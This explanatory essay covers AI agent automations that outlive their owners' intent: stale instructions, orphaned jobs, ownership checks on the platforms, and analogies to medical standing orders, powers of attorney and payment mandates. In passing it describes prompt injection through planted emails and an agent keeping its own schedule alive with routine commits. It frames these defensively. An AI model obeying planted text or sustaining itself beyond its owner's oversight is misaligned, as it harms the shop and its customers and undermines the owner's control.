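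Even so, many owners would probably not learn that an automation had expired until it stopped. That is acceptable for the refund agent, since customers can wait until morning, but not for the task that investigates failed checkouts. The failure also has to be obvious to the owner. Kim found an application that hid the error caused by its model's retirement and identified every dog as a golden retriever.

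**Stated assumptions** can help stop an outdated job before it does harm. The lead could record that parcels normally arrive within five days, that the refund policy has not changed since 12 October, and which model she tested. When the trigger fires, ordinary code could check these facts, skip the run if one has changed, and tell her why. Hermes Agent already checks whether a job has the keys and connections it needs, but a job can pass that check even if its instructions are out of date.

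Such checks work well for changes to the courier, the model or a tool. If the lead changes their mind, the checks detect it only if the lead also updates the policy. They catch an unusual event only if someone anticipated it. For example, the colleague testing the checkout could first set a "planned test" flag that stops the alert task from starting. The policy could also change during the run, so the refund tool should check it again before paying.

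The lead could also add a sentence like Xu and Wu's, telling the agent to follow the current refund policy if it conflicts with the saved instruction, and to report the difference. This is easy to do, but it gives anyone who can edit the policy some control over the agent, so the shop should let only trusted staff change the policy.

**Periodic reconfirmation** is the best way to catch a change of mind because it asks the user directly, but it's difficult to get users to read the question. Claude Code's users approved nearly every permission request they saw, and people could easily start approving a monthly "Keep this automation?" prompt out of habit.

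Suppose the lead gets that question every month but reads it properly only one time in four, at random. In the illustration, all five assumptions would then hold 58% of the time, about the same as with a careful review every six months. A careful review every three months would raise that to 74%. Asking less often is therefore better if it makes her more likely to read the question properly. A careless "yes" also leaves a record that she recently approved the instruction, which could mislead anyone who later investigates a mistake.

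The question should describe what the agent has been doing. She would probably look into it if she read, "The agent made 212 refunds last month, 190 of them for late parcels. Continue?" She would learn nothing about the new courier from a general question like "Keep this automation?" If she doesn't answer, the shop should pause the refund agent but keep the alert task running and ask someone else about it. If she has left the shop, the question may not reach anyone.

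## Automations whose owners have left or forgotten them

When the support lead leaves the shop, her refund agent may keep running because its instruction and trigger are still in place. An *orphaned automation* is one that still exists or runs when nobody responsible for it remains. Automations can be orphaned in different ways, so a check that finds one kind of missing owner may overlook another.

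Automations whose owner has left the company are the easiest to detect, because most companies close a leaver's accounts and can check the owners of their automations against the staff list. If the owner has only moved to another team, the account stays open and the check finds nothing.

**The owner has forgotten.** Suppose the programmer sets up a nightly task in March to watch for a bug in the checkout. A colleague fixes the bug in April, but the task is still running in December. The programmer still works there and is answerable for the task, so it isn't strictly orphaned and won't appear on any list of automations without owners.

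Some OpenClaw jobs have no recorded owner because people created them before OpenClaw started storing owners. Its repair tool fills in a missing account if the creator's stored identity proves whose job it is. It sensibly does not infer the owner from where a job sends its results, since the person who receives a report may not have asked for it. An administrator has to deal with the remaining jobs.

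Owners can also lose access to automations they still remember. In a March 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, *Automation not accessible by its creator*, a reply confirmed that a bug had locked a user out of their automations, apparently after they cancelled a team plan. The user had already built replacements, but someone at Cursor still had to delete the originals.

### When no news looks like good news

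Suppose the shop's bookkeeper has an agent that checks the payroll. On the 27th of each month it compares the hours people worked with the wages about to go out, and emails her only if they don't match. If the agent breaks, she gets no email, just as in a month without mistakes.

If a payroll contains a mistake in one month out of ten, the chance that a working check reports nothing for *n* months is 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three months and 28% for a year. It takes 29 months for that chance to fall below 5%.

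The agent could send a short message every month, such as "24 payslips checked, no differences", so that a missing message suggests a problem. But people get used to routine messages and may not notice when one is missing. A separate program that raises an alarm if there is no message by the 28th would be more reliable, provided the alarm goes to someone who still works there.

According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, notifications about a scheduled workflow go to whoever last changed its schedule. If that person has left the company, the workflow can fail every night and the warnings will still go to them.

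Automations that work but produce little are also hard to find. In Cursor, team administrators can view and disable a private automation, but other teammates cannot see it. The bill may be a better clue when an automation runs as its creator, because an unexplained charge on that person's own bill might remind them of it. If the automation uses a service account, its cost is harder to notice because it is included in the team's total.

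### What each platform checks

Software cannot easily tell whether anyone still feels responsible for an automation, so platforms check something simpler.

| Platform | What it checks | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Whether the owner's account exists | The next run does not start |
| Claude Code cloud tasks | Whether the GitHub connection works | Runs stop, and the task turns off after 72 hours |
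| Cursor, with a service account | Whether the service account exists | The automation stops |
| GitHub schedules | Whether the linked person's account is active | The schedule does not run |
| GitHub schedules in public repositories | Whether the repository has had any activity in 60 days | GitHub disables the schedule |
| Power Automate | Whether any owner is still in the company directory | Administrators can find and reassign the flow |
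| Microsoft's agent identities | Whether someone has named a sponsor | Nobody can create the identity |

People usually keep their GitHub account when they change jobs, and GitHub says that removing someone from an organisation does not stop the schedules linked to them. A shop could remove a programmer on his last day and reasonably, but wrongly, assume that his schedules had stopped too. In companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts centrally, closing an employee's account does stop their schedules. Schedules can also become linked to someone who never meant to take them over, such as a colleague who changes the repository's default branch.

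Claude Code's 72-hour rule isn't tied directly to departures either. If the programmer leaves but his GitHub account stays connected to Claude, the 72 hours may never start, and his runs would presumably fail only when they tried to open code he can no longer read. The rule can also turn off the tasks of someone away for a long weekend.

Anthropic's guide to scheduled tasks doesn't say what happens to an employee's tasks when they leave. Its *What happens to a user's data when they are removed* says only that removing someone from an organisation doesn't delete their account or data. The organisation can stop a former employee's task by turning off scheduled tasks for all its members, but this stops everyone else's tasks too.

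GitHub's 60-day rule wasn't designed to find missing owners; its purpose, according to GitHub's *Usage limits, billing, and administration*, is to prevent unnecessary runs. It depends on activity in the repository, so an agent that saves a change there every week could presumably keep its own schedule running, but a useful check on a finished project would stop because nobody had needed to change the code. The rule doesn't cover private repositories, where a shop would normally keep its code.

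### Handing an automation over

OpenClaw has the strictest rule for departures. If the owner's account is deleted, the next scheduled run does not start. An administrator can choose a new owner, but that person has to open the job and select "Accept and use my account". The job then runs with the new owner's access, and any run still in progress loses the old owner's access.

If the administrator proposes the transfer before the programmer leaves, the job keeps running on his account until his colleague accepts. If the shop deletes his account first, the job stops running and stays off until someone notices.

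Deleting a conversation in OpenClaw can leave the automations created in it running. OpenClaw warns users about this before deletion, but a user who proceeds may leave behind a job without the conversation that explained it. Archiving the conversation sounds milder but disables every automation tied to it.

Cursor's *Service Accounts*, by contrast, lists as an advantage that automations keep running "even as people and roles change". A resignation therefore doesn't break the nightly tests, but it also no longer prompts anyone to ask whether the tests are still useful. Cursor gives these accounts names such as `automation-<id>`, but the ID is not the automation's own, so an administrator who archives an account that looks unused may stop an automation without knowing which one.

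Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* defines an orphaned flow as one without a valid owner. Such a flow may keep running, but it may fail if it uses connections tied to the former owner's account. Administrators can find orphaned flows by looking for blanks in the owners column or by running a script that checks whether each flow has at least one owner or co-owner in the company directory. The script checks only that an account exists, so it would presumably count someone who had left if the company had disabled their account but not deleted it. It would also count a co-owner who had never opened the flow.

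Microsoft later planned a list of orphaned flows showing each flow's last owner and how many days ago it last ran, according to azurecurve's *New Functionality In Microsoft Power Automate 2024 Wave 2* (2024). A long gap suggests that a flow is safe to turn off, but a flow that produces a yearly tax report can also go months without running. Flows that ran recently need attention first because they are still taking actions.

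For AI agents, Microsoft separates two jobs that small teams usually combine. An agent identity's "owner" manages its settings and credentials, while its "sponsor" answers for why it exists and whether to keep it. The sponsor is closer to what most people mean by an answerable owner. Microsoft requires a sponsor at creation but makes the owner optional. Someone who creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor normally becomes the sponsor automatically, and so can meet the requirement without having thought about it.

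Microsoft says that when a sponsor leaves the company, the role passes automatically to their manager. However, its instructions for lifecycle workflows list this transfer as a task that an administrator selects when setting up a workflow for leavers, so a company should test the transfer before relying on it. The manager may also know nothing about the agent. If five people leave behind eight agents each, and each agent takes 20 minutes to understand, their manager needs more than 13 hours to understand them all. Microsoft's *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions* describes how administrators can reassign ownerless Copilot agents to managers in bulk, which is much faster than learning what the agents do.

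A new sponsor who is unsure about an agent can disable it. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) describes a September 2026 change to the documentation, under which sponsors need an owner or an administrator to re-enable an agent. This may make them hesitate to disable one that might be important.

### Knight Capital's unused code

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a trading function it had stopped using nine years earlier. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock-market regulator. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

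Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function called Power Peg did this too, with a counter that stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

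In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the *flag*, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had its counter.

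Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, but this made those servers start Power Peg as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute. One account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. The losses brought the firm close to bankruptcy, and the SEC fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

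An unused agent could be reactivated in much the same way. Suppose a former programmer created a Claude Code task that rewrites the discount code whenever someone adds the label "voucher" to a pull request. The team stops using the label, and the task sits idle for a year. Then a new colleague starts labelling pull requests "voucher" so that the marketing team can find them. The label triggers the old task, just as Knight's reused flag triggered old code, and the colleague has no reason to suspect it. Deleting the task when the team stopped using the label would have prevented this.

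Power Peg is an imperfect comparison because it was dormant code, whereas many orphaned automations run every day and leave records that someone could find. It also followed fixed rules and ran far faster than an agent writing emails or code could. And the case had a clearly accountable party, Knight, which the SEC fined. In its order, the SEC blamed missing tests, reviews and limits. It didn't say whether the people who wrote Power Peg had left, so the case is better evidence for removing unused automations than for naming an owner for each one.

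### How many agents have no owner

Nobody seems to have published a good count of these automations. Most of the available figures come from surveys that security companies paid for or helped to run, and those companies sell products for this problem.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes secure computing, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for its report *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). In the previous year, 82% had discovered AI agents they had not known about. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired agents fully. Token Security, which sells software that finds agents and identifies their owners, commissioned and financed the survey and helped write the questions.

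An agent is no longer unknown once a security team discovers it, so the 82% figure doesn't show that these companies "have unknown AI agents" running now, as the press release claims. Such an agent may also have had an owner all along, because the employee who built it could have been using it every day without telling the security team. The retirement figure is more relevant to orphaned automations, since a company without a process for retiring agents probably leaves some in place.

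Other surveys measure neighbouring problems:

- In Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), 78% of organisations had no policy for creating AI identities. The alliance ran this survey with Oasis Security, which sells software for managing machine accounts.
- Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 750 business leaders and found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, commissioned it.
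- Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 15% of organisations were unsure who was responsible when an agent did something unintended.

These figures are shares of organisations or respondents, not of agents, so a company with one forgotten agent among a thousand counts the same as a company that has lost track of 900. The figures suggest that poor record-keeping is common, but they don't measure how many automations are orphaned or how much harm those automations do.

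### The payroll check and the social-media poster

Suppose the bookkeeper leaves on 30 November. If the shop stops her payroll check that day, it misses no run until 27 December, so it has almost four weeks to find a new owner for the check. If she had left on 26 November, it would have had one day. A fixed grace period, such as a week, is therefore a poor fit for this job. It would be better to tell her manager on her last day which runs are due next and what depends on them.

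If nobody takes over, there is a one-in-ten chance that the December wages will contain a mistake that the check would have caught. This is a reason to keep the agent running, but only if someone other than the bookkeeper receives its findings. If the shop has closed her mailbox, nobody will see them, and if they go to her personal address, a former employee will receive details of other people's pay.

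Suppose a marketing assistant sets up an agent to post about a shop's products every weekday, then leaves in spring. The agent keeps posting in the shop's name, about 260 times a year. In October the shop recalls a mug because its handle breaks off, but the agent keeps recommending it and nobody reads the worried replies. If the shop had stopped the agent in spring, it would have lost a few posts, which someone could have written by hand if needed.

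The shop should therefore stop the poster when its owner leaves. It could let the payroll check run once more, with read-only access to the records and the results going to the manager. The two automations differ in what they can do unsupervised and how soon someone would suffer if they stopped. The person who sets up an automation usually knows both, so the shop could ask during setup and store the answers with the job.

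A check triggered by an owner's departure doesn't catch automations whose owner stays but forgets them. If the marketing assistant still worked at the shop, nothing would trigger the check. An expiry date would help. Claude Code's session tasks expire after seven days, but a limit of three months would suit the poster better. Its owner would have to renew it four times a year, and the shop would lose little if she didn't.

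Microsoft warns that disabling all of a company's agents can push teams towards other kinds of account that are harder to see. The same could happen if a rule for leavers kept breaking useful work. Staff might start running important jobs on a shared password, which would still work after people left and could not be traced to any one person.

An agent that pays the wages, rather than checking them, would be the hardest to deal with. If it stops, 24 people may not get paid on time, and if it continues, it moves money every month under the authority of someone who has left. Neither is acceptable, so the shop should name a second owner before it switches the agent on. Microsoft has allowed several owners for Copilot agents since August 2026, according to itelio's *M365 Copilot Agent now support multiple users*. But two owners can each assume the other is watching the agent, so the second should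 run the payroll at least once while the first is still there to answer questions.

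## Standing orders and powers of attorney

An agent that pays wages after its owner has left is acting on permission given in advance by someone who can no longer supervise it. Doctors and families faced this problem long before software agents existed. A doctor may sign an order under which nurses vaccinate patients the doctor never meets, and an elderly father may authorise his daughter to pay his bills once he can't. OpenClaw uses the hospitals' term, "standing order", which banks also use for a fixed regular payment. According to OpenClaw's *Standing orders*, a standing order gives an agent "permanent operating authority" over a defined area of work.

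### Permanent authority in a text file

The owner writes the order in plain language, usually in a file called `AGENTS.md` that OpenClaw loads in every session. The order has a *scope* (what the agent may do), *triggers* (when it should act), *approval gates* (which actions need a person's agreement first) and *escalation rules* (when it must stop and ask for help).

In one example, the agent is allowed to compile data, write a report and deliver it every Friday at 4 p.m. without approval, but it must escalate if a data source is unavailable or a figure is more than two standard deviations from normal. If the figures follow a bell curve, each one will cross that limit by chance in about 4.6% of weeks. With ten independent figures, at least one would cross it in about 37% of weeks, and the owner might soon stop reading the warnings.

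The order does not start a run, so OpenClaw tells owners to create a separate automation whose prompt refers to the order instead of repeating it. When the owner changes the file containing the order, every automation that refers to it uses the new version.

Another example is an agent that drafts and schedules social-media posts. The owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has "standing approval". The agent must also never identify itself as AI in public, so readers may not realise that no person checked the post.

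A trial period is sensible, but this one ends after 30 days however well the agent has done. The agent drafts posts from Tuesday to Thursday, so at one a day the owner sees about 13. If one post in ten contains a serious mistake, there is a 25% chance that none of those 13 does. Standing approval would also take effect on day 31 if the owner had rejected half the posts or read none of them. Requiring 50 approved posts in a row would be safer, since an agent with that error rate would have only a 0.5% chance of passing, but the trial would take about 17 weeks.

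"Permanent operating authority" also overstates what the file grants. The owner can delete the file at any time, and the agent's tools and logins come from its settings, not the file. The approval gates are written instructions too, so they work only when the model follows them, unless the owner also sets them in the software.

### A nurse, a patient and a signed protocol

*Using Standing Orders for Administering Vaccines* (2023), from the US organisation Immunize.org, describes standing orders in medicine. A doctor or another authorised practitioner approves a written protocol. Where state law allows it, trained staff such as nurses and pharmacists may then assess and vaccinate patients without a doctor examining each one first.

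Suppose a 70-year-old man comes to a clinic for a flu vaccine.

1. The nurse confirms that the order covers him. It covers all adults and recommends a stronger vaccine for people over 65.
2. She asks about earlier reactions. He mentions an egg allergy, which is no reason to refuse, whereas a serious allergic reaction to an earlier dose would rule out the same vaccine.
3. He looks feverish. The protocol lists moderate illness as a reason for caution but not as a ban, so she has to decide whether to go ahead.
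4. If she does, she gives him an information sheet and the injection, and records the batch number. The protocol also covers what to do if he collapses and how to report a bad reaction.

At step three she can ask for help. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Inactivated Influenza Vaccine (IIV) protocol for 9 years and older* has a space for the name and phone number of a medical consultant.

| | OpenClaw's weekly report | The flu vaccine |
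|---|---|---|
| Scope | Compile, write and deliver the report | Assess adults and vaccinate them |
| Trigger | Friday at 4 p.m. | An adult who needs the vaccine |
| Approval gate | None for a standard report | None for a suitable patient |
| Escalation | Missing data or an unusual figure | A question the protocol does not settle |

The two orders are much alike on paper, but the medical order works partly because of rules about the person who carries it out. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health (2025) limits its flu order to local health staff whom the law already authorises to give the vaccine, so the order itself does not qualify anyone. The State of Oregon's similar order for COVID-19 vaccines still requires the practitioner to determine whether the vaccine is appropriate for the patient.

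Hospitals also have to control the order itself. eCFR's *Condition of participation* (2021), the federal regulation on hospital records (42 CFR 482.24), sets four conditions for using standing orders:

- The medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders have reviewed and approved the order.
- It is consistent with nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines.
- The same groups review it regularly to check that it is still useful and safe.
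- A practitioner responsible for the patient promptly dates, times and signs it in that patient's record.

A yearly review meets the third condition, and that frequency is reasonable given how quickly publishers revised their COVID-19 recommendations. An OpenClaw owner, by contrast, can write an order alone and never look at it again. OpenClaw recommends updating orders and reading the agent's logs every week, but an order remains in force if the owner does neither.

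The US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires an authorised practitioner to sign hospital drug orders, except those for flu and pneumococcal vaccines. Staff may give these vaccines under a physician-approved policy after checking the patient for contraindications. The exception depends on the treatment, so a nurse who has made no mistakes for 30 days still needs a signed order to give morphine. OpenClaw's social-media agent, by contrast, gains the right to post without approval as time passes, whatever the post is about.

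A general order also doesn't prove that a particular patient needed treatment. According to the American Medical Association's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?*, Medicare pays only if the record ties each service to a treating clinician and shows that it was necessary for that patient. The shop could likewise require its agent to record why each complaint deserved a refund, instead of citing the instruction to refund small ones.

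### How a power of attorney ends

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the *principal*, authorises another to act in their name. A limited power covers a particular job, such as selling a house, while a general power covers most of the principal's affairs. Suppose the shop's founder signs a general power for her brother before her operation, so that he can pay the staff and suppliers. Lawyers would call him her agent, but *legal agent* is clearer here because he is a person with duties, not a program.

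The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, covers how such authority begins and the several ways it can end. It begins when the principal communicates to the legal agent that he may act for her. If the law requires a signed document, she is generally not bound without one.

| Event | The brother's authority | An AI agent's saved instruction |
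|---|---|---|
| She changes her mind | Ends when he has notice | Keeps firing until someone changes it |
| She permanently loses mental capacity | Ends when he has notice, unless the document provides otherwise | Keeps firing |
| She dies | Ends when he has notice | Keeps firing |
| Circumstances change so that she would no longer want him to act | Ends when he should reasonably conclude this | Keeps firing, though the agent may notice |

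A power of attorney is *durable* if it remains valid after the person who granted it loses capacity. People sign durable powers because they expect a time when they cannot supervise anyone, so they usually think hard about whom to trust. An instruction to an AI agent is durable by default, although the agent's owner may never have considered losing capacity while it is active. The instruction also stays in effect after the owner dies, whereas even a durable power ends at death.

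The word "notice" is harder to apply to software than it seems. The brother would probably hear of his sister's death from the hospital or the family. The shop's agent might receive an email saying "the owner died on Sunday, please stop all payments". A grieving relative or a stranger who wants to disrupt the shop could have sent it, and a well-defended agent would treat it as untrusted text in either case. The brother would make a phone call to check such a message. For the agent, someone has to decide beforehand whose word counts and what the agent should do until that person replies.

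Telling the brother that his authority has ended isn't always enough either. A supplier who has dealt with him for months may still reasonably believe that he acts for the founder, and he can bind her as long as that belief is reasonable. This is called *apparent authority*, and it is a reason for the shop to tell suppliers when it retires an agent that used to write to them.

### What the principal wants now

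A legal agent also must work out what a standing permission covers. Section 2.02 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces, gives him authority for what the principal designated or implied, and for acts "necessary or incidental" to her objectives. Both depend on what he reasonably understands her to want when he decides how to act. He must read her words as he knows she means them or, if he doesn't know, as a reasonable person in his position would.

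The casebook's example is a driver who has to deliver a package across the country. He may buy petrol on the principal's behalf because the trip requires it, but he may not buy a games console.

In a harder example, a photographer's business manager has permission to endorse and deposit cheques. A magazine sends a cheque with a line on the back saying that endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine. The manager believes she may deposit cheques but not make other agreements, so under section 2.02 she seems to have no authority to give up the photographer's claims. An AI agent could meet the same problem if the shop asked it to download invoices from a courier's website and the site first required it to accept new contract terms. The agent would have to click "I agree" to complete the task, but a reasonable assistant would ask first.

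The phrase about *when* the legal agent decides matters most for old instructions. Suppose the lead has instructed a human assistant in writing to refund small complaints. In November he attends a meeting where she says she would rather replace broken mugs. Nobody edits his instruction, but he knows what she now wants, so he no longer has authority to refund a broken mug. An AI agent with the same instruction would not have been at the meeting. Giving it the minutes might help, although the coding agents in Xu and Wu's tests mostly followed outdated instructions.

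DeMott (2015), the Restatement's chief drafter, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* why the law puts so much weight on the principal's present wishes. DeMott describes a legal agent as an extension of the principal, who can give new instructions at any time. But the principal consents in advance to being bound to outsiders, and that consent can hold her to a later transaction that she would by then prefer to refuse. If the assistant had missed the meeting and promised a customer a refund, the shop would have to honour it.

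The law requires more detailed consent when a legal agent wants to do something disloyal, such as buying the principal's property for himself. The agent must disclose the important facts, and the principal must consent to either a specific act or a type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A shop owner could similarly give an AI agent a general instruction for routine refunds and require separate consent for anything the owner wouldn't expect it to do.

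### Contracts that nobody read

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. According to DeMott, someone who owes no duty of loyalty is not an agent under US law, however closely the relationship resembles agency, and software owes no legal duties. Lawmakers have therefore treated automated systems as tools and asked whether the people using them are bound by what the systems do.

In the United States, the main rule comes from section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* and the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* are two states' versions, with the same wording. Two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.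 If the shop's agent offers a customer a new mug in return for the broken pieces, and he posts them, the shop can't escape the deal just because its staff were asleep. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in July 2024, goes further. It has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the two sides can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out, even if the result was unexpected and that person knew nothing of the individual steps. For the refund agent, that person would almost certainly be the shop, which deployed it, set its limits and benefits from its work.

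Businesses that want their own procedure may soon have standard terms to copy. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, protects the user from some surprises. The other side cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it *and* the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose a country has enacted the article and the shop's agent makes one of these mistakes:

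- It promises $18,000 for an $18 mug. The shop could not have expected that, and the customer must realise it, so he cannot hold the shop to the promise.
- It offers $25 for the mug. He may well take this for goodwill, so the article doesn't help the shop.
- It refunds 40 customers for late parcels. They have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the shop probably can't use the article to recover its $720.
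- It makes a promise because a customer planted an instruction in his email. He knows that the shop did not intend this, so he cannot rely on it.

A court could ask what a human assistant reasonably understood his instructions to mean. UNCITRAL considered guidance on how to judge a person's state of mind when a machine acts, including the suggestion that it might be inferred from the system's design, but left the matter to judges. The model law therefore makes it easy to identify the person to whom an action is attributed, but doesn't establish what that person intended. It also separates attribution from liability, which depends on other law. Moral responsibility is a separate question from both.

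### The trustee argument

Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, argues in *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that OpenClaw resembles a legal agent because the user delegates a goal, the software chooses the method, and the consequences fall on the user. He argues that it is even more like a *trustee*, someone who looks after property for another person's benefit. He distinguishes trustees by four features: standing authority, discretion, loyalty to a beneficiary, and accountability to people who may never have authorised the relationship. OpenClaw seems to have at least the first two, because it runs continuously, wakes itself on a timer and decides what to do.

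Ma also sets out where the comparison fails. OpenClaw has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it. It holds no title to property, and its "fiduciary duty" is only text in a prompt.

These gaps are serious, and the first half of the argument is also weaker than it looks. Standing authority and discretion don't distinguish a trustee from the founder's brother, who has both under his power of attorney. DeMott distinguishes a trustee, who acts as a substitute and serves the beneficiary's interests, from a legal agent, who remains under the principal's control. An OpenClaw owner can rewrite the standing order at any time, which makes the software look more like an extension of the owner than a substitute.

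DeMott's account of *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013) shows how much control matters. The sponsors of a California ballot measure wanted to defend it in court as agents of the state. The US Supreme Court refused to treat them as agents because they answered to nobody and owed the state no duty of loyalty. An OpenClaw agent with an active owner answers to that owner but owes no duty of loyalty. Once the owner has left or died, the agent no longer answers to anyone either.

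The trustee comparison fits best when an automation keeps running after its owner has gone, although a trust is meant to outlast the person who set it up and the automation does so by accident. But a court can replace a trustee who dies or behaves badly, and beneficiaries can demand accounts. The shop's customers and staff have no such power over the automation.

### When software takes the nurse's place

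Written limits also work well for AI agents, and software can enforce some of them better than people do. If the founder's power of attorney limits her brother to payments of $5,000, he can still try to send $50,000, and she may have to sue him to recover it. A payment tool with that limit blocks the transfer.

An agent can exercise only some of the judgement that a person brings to a standing order. The nurse could see that her patient was feverish without being told. An agent can read a complaint carefully, perhaps more carefully than a tired clerk, but it has only the information its tools supply. It can also stop and ask, as a standing order may require, but nobody may be available to answer during a 3 a.m. run.

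The brother's and the nurse's duties do not carry over to an AI agent. "Act in the owner's interest" is a useful line in a prompt, but a court can enforce the brother's duty of loyalty. He must also stay within his authority and follow lawful instructions, and he may have to pay for the damage if he doesn't. A nurse who ignores a protocol can lose her licence. The shop can switch its agent off, but that would not compensate anyone. The shop might have a claim against the software supplier, which UNCITRAL's model law does not affect, but it would first have to show that the supplier was at fault.

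Businesses can replace some of this by adding human checks. As in a hospital, someone other than the author could approve each standing order and review it every year. Hospitals also have a practitioner sign for each use of an order in the patient's record, often after the treatment. Similarly, the shop's lead could sign for the night's refunds each morning, or refuse to sign and try to reverse them. With 50 refunds a night she would probably start signing without reading, so she could exempt refunds under $20, much as hospitals exempt flu vaccines.

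## Payment mandates and purchases made by agents

Banks also use the term "standing order", but for something much narrower than a doctor's protocol. For example, a tenant in Berlin might use one to have her bank send her landlord €900 in rent on the first of each month until she cancels. She sets the amount and the date, so neither the bank nor the landlord has anything to decide.

When a customer's electricity bill varies, a standing order would usually pay the wrong sum, so the customer signs a *direct debit mandate* instead. Oracle's *SEPA Direct Debit Mandate*, a guide to banking software, defines this as the debtor's consent for the creditor to start collections. The customer gives permission once, and the electricity company then chooses when to collect and how much. Direct debits therefore separated authorizing a payment from initiating it long before AI agents did.

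### How direct debits protect the payer

The mandate gives the company a lot of power. It names who may collect but usually sets no maximum, and the company keeps the document, so the tenant's bank may never have seen it. The direct debit rules in SEPA, the Single Euro Payments Area, make up for this mainly by making payments easy to reverse.

| Safeguard | Period | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
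| Advance notice | Two weeks before collection, unless the parties agree otherwise | A surprise bill or an empty account |
| Refund without giving a reason | Eight weeks after the debit | A wrong amount under a valid mandate |
| Refund of an unauthorized payment | 13 months after the debit | A collection without a valid mandate |
| Lapse of an unused mandate | 36 months after the last collection | An old permission coming back into use |

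The notice period and the lapse rule come from *Timelines for SEPA Direct Debit*, a guide for businesses by the bank ABN AMRO. The refund periods come from the European Payments Council's *The SEPA direct debit schemes ensure complete consumer protection* (2010). The council also publishes the scheme's rulebook, most recently the *2025 SEPA Direct Debit Core rulebook version 1.1* (2025).

The eight-week refund is unusual because it applies even to payments the customer authorized. If the company collects €900 instead of €90, the tenant doesn't have to prove what she agreed to. According to GoCardless, which collects direct debits for businesses, her bank returns the money immediately and the payment system reclaims it from the company. The company can still demand the €90 she owes. Making the company pursue payment is reasonable, since it chose the amount.

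This protection works only if she reads her statements. If a monthly charge has been too high for a year, at most the last two debits fall within the eight-week limit. For older ones, she needs to show that the payment was unauthorized. Showing that there was no mandate is enough, according to BaFin's *What is the time limit for objecting to a direct debit payment?* (2012), guidance from Germany's financial regulator. Businesses that pay through a separate B2B scheme can get refunds only for unauthorized payments, within 13 months.

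A rule like the 36-month lapse could have disabled Knight Capital's abandoned code, which had gone unused for years. But each collection restarts the 36-month period, so the mandate for a forgotten gym membership that costs €30 a month never lapses. The same rule would miss an orphaned agent that runs every night, because the agent is never idle.

### Google's two mandates

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for proving that a person authorized an agent's purchase. More than 60 firms supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for logging in without passwords. The alliance announced in April 2026 that it would draw on AP2 for its own standards (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

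Early articles about AP2 describe intent, cart and payment mandates. Version 0.2, set out in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, has only two kinds:

- The **Checkout Mandate** covers what the agent may buy, and goes to the merchant.
- The **Payment Mandate** covers how much it may pay, to whom and by what means. It goes to the companies that handle the payment.

Either kind of mandate can be *open*, setting limits on a purchase whose details are not yet known, or *closed*, authorizing a single purchase at a stated price.

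When the person is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price. The person then sees the purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code rather than a language model. She approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, which creates two signed closed mandates. The payment company and the merchant check them before the sale goes through.

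When she will be absent, the purchase takes five steps:

1. The agent tells her what it thinks she wants and drafts two open mandates. She approves them on the trusted surface. Both include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
2. Later, the agent finds something that seems to fit and gets the merchant's signed record of the cart.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key and presents them together with the open ones.
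4. The payment company checks the price and payee against her limits and releases a payment token. The merchant checks the cart against her other limits and takes the payment.
5. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2 lets the company that provides the agent make the first signature on the user's behalf after she consents on the company's screen. Anyone who relies on that signature is trusting the company to have accurately shown her what she was agreeing to.

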